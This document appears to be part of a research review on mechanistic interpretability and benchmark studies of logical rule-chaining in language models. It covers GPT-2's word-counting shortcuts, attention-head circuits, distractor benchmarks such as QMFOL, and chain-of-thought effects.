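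In ChainRuler, the repeated term is usually not one of the answer options. In the puzzle about Jill, the rules that lead from "green" to "guilty" mention "loud" twice. A head that made "loud" less likely would not help the model choose between "guilty" and "innocent", each of which occurs once. The model has to find which one the rules connect to "green", and no part of the syllogism circuit clearly does that.

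If a distractor also ends in "guilty", the right answer becomes a repeated word, and suppressing repeated words would make GPT-2 less likely to choose it. GPT-2 did better on such problems, so copying must have outweighed suppression there. The balance between the two seems to depend on the text. In the syllogism too, some heads promote B while others suppress it, and the wording of one premise can change which effect is stronger.

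In *From Indirect Object Identification to Syllogisms*, Saraipour and Zhang (2025) studied a task that does include a distractor. They prompted GPT-2 Small with texts about the truth of lettered statements. In the simplest kind, P is true, Q matches P, and the model has to say whether Q is true or false. The right answer's logit was on average 1.86 higher than the wrong one's, making the right answer about six times as probable.

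Five heads that attend to the truth value and copy it were enough to produce this result, and earlier heads hardly affected them. Some of these heads attend from "Q" to "matches", which Saraipour and Zhang interpret as a logical understanding of equivalence. That interpretation seems too strong, since the text contains only one truth value and a program could simply copy it.

Copying fails if P and Q are opposites, because the right answer doesn't appear in the text. Instead, some heads lower the score of "true", and other parts of the model then raise the scores of both "true" and "false", leaving "false" ahead. GPT-2 did worse when the text said that P was false, often answering that Q was false too, whereas a general rule for negation would work in both directions.

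With the distractor, the text says that P is true, Q matches P and R is false, and then asks about Q. "True" and "false" each occur once, and "false" comes last, so neither counting nor a preference for recent words gives the right answer. GPT-2 Small still favoured the right answer, with an average logit difference of 1.31. Two heads in layer 5 attend from the question about Q back to a matching premise, which is a step towards finding the relevant statement. But in the examples that Saraipour and Zhang print, the distractor always comes after the relevant statements, so choosing the first truth value would also give the right answer. Moving the distractor to the beginning in half of the problems would test whether GPT-2 does this.

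### Circuits in larger models

Researchers have found heads with more clearly inference-like roles in larger models. *A Implies B* (2024) examined Mistral-7B and the 9- and 27-billion-parameter versions of Google's Gemma 2. Each problem had two rules, such as "A or B implies C" and "D implies E", three facts about which letters were true, and a question about C or E. After a few solved examples, the models wrote a short proof. The paper analyzed the point just before the first word of that proof, when the model must already have selected the fact to begin with.

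All three models had four groups of heads:

| Role | What the heads do |
|---|---|
| Locating the rule | Attend from the letter in the question to the rule that ends in it |
| Moving the rule | Carry information about that rule to the place where the proof begins |
| Processing the facts | Attend to the facts that the rule needs |
| Deciding | Attend to the letter with which the proof should begin |

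In Gemma-2-9B, one rule-locating head placed over 85% of its attention on the consequent of the right rule. Some experiments swapped the order of the rules to check that such heads responded to the rule and not to its position. Unlike the syllogism, ChainRuler requires a model to find the relevant rule among others. The Gemma heads may still find the rule by matching letters, but they use the match to select a premise, whereas head 11.10 matches letters to avoid a word.

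*Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Propositional Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2026) covers eleven kinds of logical rule and problems of one or two steps. The models tested came from the Qwen3, Llama 3.1 and Mistral families and had to answer immediately. Facts mattered most in the early layers, logical expressions in the middle layers and the question in the late layers. This order stayed the same when the expressions came before the facts in the text. Chen and colleagues identified attention heads that mark where one part of the problem ends, heads that pass information along within a part, and heads that look up whether a letter is true.

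The analysis included only pairs of problems with opposite answers where the model had solved both. Qwen3-8B solved both problems in 75% of pairs, but Mistral-7B did so in only 35%, compared with 25% expected from guessing. Many of Mistral's successes may therefore have been luck, which makes its results weaker evidence about how a model reasons when it succeeds.

Nguyen and colleagues studied models that write out their steps. At each step, the model has to choose a premise, decide whether it needs another one, and choose a rule. For each decision, they found that about 3% of the heads had a large effect. Patching these heads restored nearly all of the clean behaviour for choosing premises and rules, and roughly 60% to 85% for deciding whether another premise was needed. The heads that matched a rule's conditions against the proved facts came earliest, before those that chose the rule.

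When they disabled the most important heads for all three decisions, again about 3% of the total, the share of correct steps on their own problems fell almost to zero. Disabling the same number of random heads lowered it much less. The models could still write text in the format of a proof, but the steps no longer followed from the premises.

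## How later models do on rule-chaining problems

Later models solve much longer rule-chaining problems, so GPT-2's failure on ChainRuler does not reflect a limit of language models in general. The best of them rarely err, even when the distractors share words with the rules needed to solve the problem. How they do it is less clear, because several of the newer tests allow shortcuts that ChainRuler's random distractors would have exposed.

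### Chains of up to 128 rules

In November 2026, Islam and colleagues published a test of sixteen open-weight models with up to 27 billion parameters. In the simplest part, each problem gives one fact and a chain of 1 to 128 rules, and the model has to say whether the last term of the chain is "True", "False" or "Indeterminate". The terms are random strings.

Seven of the sixteen models are instruction-tuned, meaning their makers trained them further to follow requests. They could write at most 128 tokens, too few to spell out a long chain. The other nine are reasoning models, which could write up to 8,192.

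With 128 rules, all seven instruction-tuned models got 20 out of 20 problems right. The only models that fell below 95% at any length were two reasoning models from DeepSeek's R1 family, which scored 85% and 70% on the longest chains. Twenty problems is a small sample, so even a perfect score is compatible with a true accuracy of about 84%.

Distractors lowered scores more. With a chain of four rules and up to 128 distractors, nine models stayed at 95% or above. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B fell to 90% with 32 distractors, and the 14-billion-parameter R1 model fell to 65% with 64. With 128 distractors, the lowest scores were 80%.

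Most of the models did poorly on problems with contradictory premises. In these problems, the rules lead from X₀ through X₂ to X₅, and X₀ holds, but another premise is that X₂ is false. Islam and colleagues accepted only "Indeterminate" as the answer to whether X₅ is true. Six of the seven instruction-tuned models never gave that answer, and the other gave it once in 320 problems. The reasoning models scored between 7.5% and 72.5%. The position of the contradiction made a large difference for some of them. An R1 model with 8 billion parameters got 90% right when the contradiction came last and 55% when it came first, but two larger reasoning models did better when it came first.

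The low scores may reflect the scoring more than the models' logic. In classical logic anything follows from contradictory premises, so "True" is a defensible answer. The prompt also lacked an instruction to answer "Indeterminate" when premises conflict. Islam and colleagues acknowledge both points.

### What a program without inference would score

In the problems without contradictions, the right answer is always "True", and the distractors are not supposed to mention the queried term. Very simple programs would therefore get perfect scores:

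| Program | Long chains | Distractors | Contradictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers "True" | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Answers "True" if any rule ends in the queried term | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Applies modus ponens and ignores contradictions | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Applies modus ponens and looks for contradictions | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The instruction-tuned models scored 100% on the longest chains, between 80% and 100% with the most distractors tested, and almost 0% on contradictions. Any of the first three programs fits these scores about equally well. A fixed habit of answering "True" could explain most of the models' success, but not all of the results, because some of these models answered incorrectly when there were many distractors.

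These models probably did not follow all 128 rules one at a time. Gemma 4 12B, one of the seven, has 48 layers, too few for a method that needs one layer per rule. Merging neighbouring rules in pairs would take only seven rounds, because 2⁷ is 128. Llama 3.1 8B also got every 128-rule problem right. Yet when Nguyen and colleagues gave it problems with just 8 to 18 facts and rules and had it write out its steps, only about half of the steps were correct. Their task was harder in one respect, because the model also had to follow the order of steps shown in the solved examples.

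Islam and colleagues say that the test needs a balance of right answers. ChainRuler suggests a further change, which is to let distractors end in the queried term. For example:

- Jill is green. If someone is green, then they are loud. If someone is tall, then they are guilty. Is Jill guilty?

The answer here is "Indeterminate", but a program that only looks for a rule ending in "guilty" would say "True".

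### Distractors that share words with the rules

*QMFOL* (Zheng, Zhao and colleagues, June 2026) avoids the worst of these flaws. It tests models on 2,880 generated problems in which the statement to judge is true, false or unknown equally often, so always giving the same answer scores one third. The problems use monadic first-order logic, which describes things by their properties and includes statements about every thing or some thing. The longest chains have 20 steps, and many rules have several conditions or several possible outcomes.

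Each problem has 0, 5, 10, 15 or 20 distractor rules. These share predicates with the necessary rules, so a model can't dismiss them just because their vocabulary is unfamiliar. Some are copies of a necessary rule with one predicate replaced. For example, the program might change "perishable food served hot is not sour" to "perishable food served frozen is not sour". Others link a predicate from the problem to new ones.

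Eight models or settings took the test. "Reasoning" in the table means that the model could think at length before responding:

| Model | No distractors | 10 | 20 | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, reasoning | 99.7% | 98.6% | 98.8% | −0.9 |
| GPT-5.4, reasoning | 98.1% | 97.4% | 96.4% | −1.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, reasoning | 92.4% | 91.0% | 89.8% | −2.6 |
| Qwen3.5-27B, reasoning | 97.2% | 92.2% | 87.9% | −9.4 |
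| Claude Sonnet 4.6, reasoning | 85.9% | 79.0% | 76.6% | −9.4 |
| GPT-5.4, no reasoning | 68.1% | 60.9% | 54.7% | −13.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, no reasoning | 87.7% | 73.1% | 66.2% | −21.5 |
| Qwen3-32B, reasoning | 76.7% | 62.0% | 50.4% | −26.4 |

Distractors also make a problem longer, which could lower accuracy by itself. To test this, Zheng and colleagues added 600 tokens of filler, about the length of 20 distractors, to the problems without distractors. Qwen3-32B, the model whose accuracy had dropped the most with distractors, still scored 75.7% with filler, so length explains very little of its drop to 50.4%. But the filler contained no rules, so the experiment can't show whether the shared predicates lowered accuracy or whether any 20 extra rules would have. Adding 20 rules with unrelated predicates would distinguish between these explanations.

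Even the weakest result is well above one third, while GPT-2 scored below that. The comparison is slightly unfair to GPT-2 because ChainRuler's distractors often end in a wrong answer, whereas QMFOL's are not designed to favour any answer.

A test where the answer is always "True" can miss how badly a model does on false statements. Claude Sonnet 4.6 got 98.0% of the true statements right but only 67.5% of the false ones, while Gemini 3.1 Pro got 100% and 99.3%. GPT-5.4 without reasoning got only 11.9% of the false statements right, far below chance, because it called nearly all the others "Unknown". With reasoning, it got 93.9% right.

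QMFOL also has a possible shortcut. Because of how its problems are built, true conclusions are usually if-then statements, such as "if a food item is served hot, then it is not sour", while false ones are usually statements that something has several properties at once. A model trained on these problems could learn to guess the label from the form of the conclusion. The tested models weren't trained on them, so the shortcut probably didn't help them much.

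Outside knowledge also interferes with some later models' reasoning. DeepSeek-V3.2 with reasoning scored 96.7% on problems about universities and 77.9% on problems about mathematics, although the logical structures were the same. In one problem, one premise is that every natural number is a multiple of 2. The model's answer, that no natural number is a Mersenne number, relied on the outside fact that Mersenne numbers are odd and didn't follow from the premises.

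### Direct answers and written steps

In QMFOL, turning reasoning on raised GPT-5.4's overall accuracy from 60.3% to 97.4% and DeepSeek-V3.2's from 76.2% to 90.9%. Even with reasoning off, DeepSeek-V3.2 wrote an explanation before its answer, and one of the printed explanations has at least ten steps. Answers with no written steps might have been even less accurate.

Vompa and Tammet made a cleaner comparison with the released models of about 30 billion parameters mentioned earlier. They gave each model the same facts and rules, with chains of up to six steps. One prompt forbade intermediate steps, and the other asked for them and showed one example of a step. With chain of thought, Qwen3 30B was right more than 90% of the time on both rule-priority and label-priority problems. Writing out its steps was not enough for IBM's Granite, which still did poorly.

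Direct answers were much worse. The models were already guessing on two-step label-priority problems, while their accuracy on rule-priority problems fell below 70% only on chains longer than two steps. Consequent counts help only with rule-priority problems, so models that relied partly on counts would be expected to show this difference. But the two kinds of problem also differ in other ways, and nobody has tested the explanation on these models by changing only the counts.

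Vompa and Tammet conclude that the models have learned the logic but can't carry out several steps in a single pass through their layers. That seems right for Qwen3, since the same weights solve the problems when the model can write out its steps. It would be a poor explanation of GPT-2, whose written elaborations mostly gave it different words to count. The guessing on two-step problems makes the perfect scores on 128-rule chains look even less like the result of inference.

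Models have a similar weakness when they directly answer questions about remembered facts. A model may link the first and last items of a chain without using the ones between them. *Opening the Black Box*, a 2026 survey, describes a test in which removing such shortcuts cut performance by nearly a factor of three, and treats this as evidence that much of the apparent reasoning was illusory.

### Shared words inside a chain of thought

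A model that writes out its steps can still rely on superficial cues when it chooses which premise to use next. Aoki and colleagues studied that choice in 2024 with artificial arithmetic problems as well as the school problems mentioned earlier. A typical problem gives the number of apples Peggy has, how many more Walter has than Peggy, and how many more Judy has than Walter, and the model must work out how many Judy has. The distractor is again about Judy's mother.

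On the artificial problems, PaLM 2 used an ordinary distractor in its steps 10.3% of the time and one that shared a name with the question 42.3% of the time. For Llama 2 13B, the rates were 32.6% and 67.7%. GPT-3.5 used ordinary distractors more often (21.0%) than those that shared a name with the question (15.0%), but it used distractors that came first in the problem 49.0% of the time. GPT-4 almost never used any of them.

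In a second experiment, Aoki and colleagues measured when the models followed such cues. They gave a model the correct steps up to some point in a five-step problem and recorded which premise it used next. After "Peggy has 5 apples", for instance, the model could use the premise about Walter, which leads to the answer, or the one about Judy's mother, which doesn't. Both premises mention Peggy, but only the one about Judy's mother shares a name with the question. The researchers also added premises until every name appeared equally often, so that the model could not choose by counting names.

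In the early steps, where the models relied on such cues most, they usually chose the distractor more than half the time. This reliance declined most clearly in PaLM 2 and GPT-4 as they got closer to the answer. GPT-4 was nearly unaffected by the one irrelevant sentence in the simpler experiment, but it had more trouble when every step offered a plausible wrong choice. Aoki and colleagues suggest that the models can look ahead only a few steps and fall back on shared words when the goal is further away.

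Reasoning models still respond to similar cues. In *Lost in the Noise* (2026), accuracy fell and the models wrote more when distractors more closely resembled the question. Longer distractors did not lengthen the output, so the resemblance caused the extra writing. The models seem to have used that extra writing to check whether the distractors were relevant.

The written steps may also help in ways that have little to do with their order. *What Does Chain-of-Thought Contribute at Probe Time?* (2026) describes experiments that shuffled the words of written rationales, leaving only short runs of neighbouring words intact, and then inserted the rationales into a model's input. Quite short runs preserved the benefit, although shuffling the question in the same way destroyed its meaning. Wikipedia passages on the same topic and of about the same length gave almost no benefit. So the rationale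 has to contain the right combinations of words, but a model reading it may not need them arranged as an argument. These results concern how a model uses a finished rationale, and producing one could still take inference.

### Word counts against validity

Repetition still affects later models, but less uniformly than it did GPT-2. *Not All Answers Are Contextually Persuadable* (2026) tested what happens when the same assertion is repeated after a question with no new evidence. Some answers changed immediately, some changed after several repetitions, and others never changed. Eventually, further repetition had no effect. But in ChainRuler, GPT-2's score for the right answer was still rising when the predicate occurred six times. The tests differ because a repeated assertion states an answer outright, while a distractor only mentions it in a rule.

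A stricter test makes the words identical and varies only the logic. One approach, in *LogicSkills* (2026), pairs each valid argument with five invalid ones that have the same premises, so word counts in the premises alone can't identify the valid argument. Kean and Boix-Adsera (2026), in *Logical subspace in LLMs*, went further and matched the whole argument. Take the rule "If the desk is cool, then it is pink":

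| Fact | Conclusion | Valid? |
|---|---|---|
| The desk is cool. | The desk is pink. | Yes, by modus ponens |
| The desk is pink. | The desk is cool. | No |
| The desk is not pink. | The desk is not cool. | Yes, by modus tollens |
| The desk is not cool. | The desk is not pink. | No |

Word counts in the premises and conclusion can't distinguish the valid arguments from the invalid ones, because "cool" and "pink" each occur twice in all four, and each valid argument has an invalid partner with the same number of "not"s. A model using the unused-predicate strategy, which could explain much of GPT-2's success after fine-tuning, would accept all four conclusions. To do better, a model has to track which predicate is in the if-part.

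Qwen3-8B and Gemma 4 12B made almost no errors on about 10,700 such arguments, answering with a single digit and no written steps. The set included rules with negated consequents and a version with invented words. This is good evidence that fairly small current models can tell which direction a rule runs when they answer directly.

To find where this ability resides, Kean and Boix-Adsera removed two of the 4,096 dimensions of Qwen's internal state and one of Gemma's 3,840, in each case at a single layer near the middle of the network. Accuracy on the arguments fell to about chance, while factual knowledge and multiplication largely survived. They describe the removed dimensions as core machinery for logic. One dimension seems too small for that, but it is enough to hold a "valid" or "invalid" answer that earlier layers have already computed. Their measurements fit this reading, because the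 answer first becomes easy to detect at around the same layers.

Each of these arguments has only one rule, so a model could judge them all correctly and still fail to find the right rules among ChainRuler's distractors, or to link several rules without writing out the intermediate steps.
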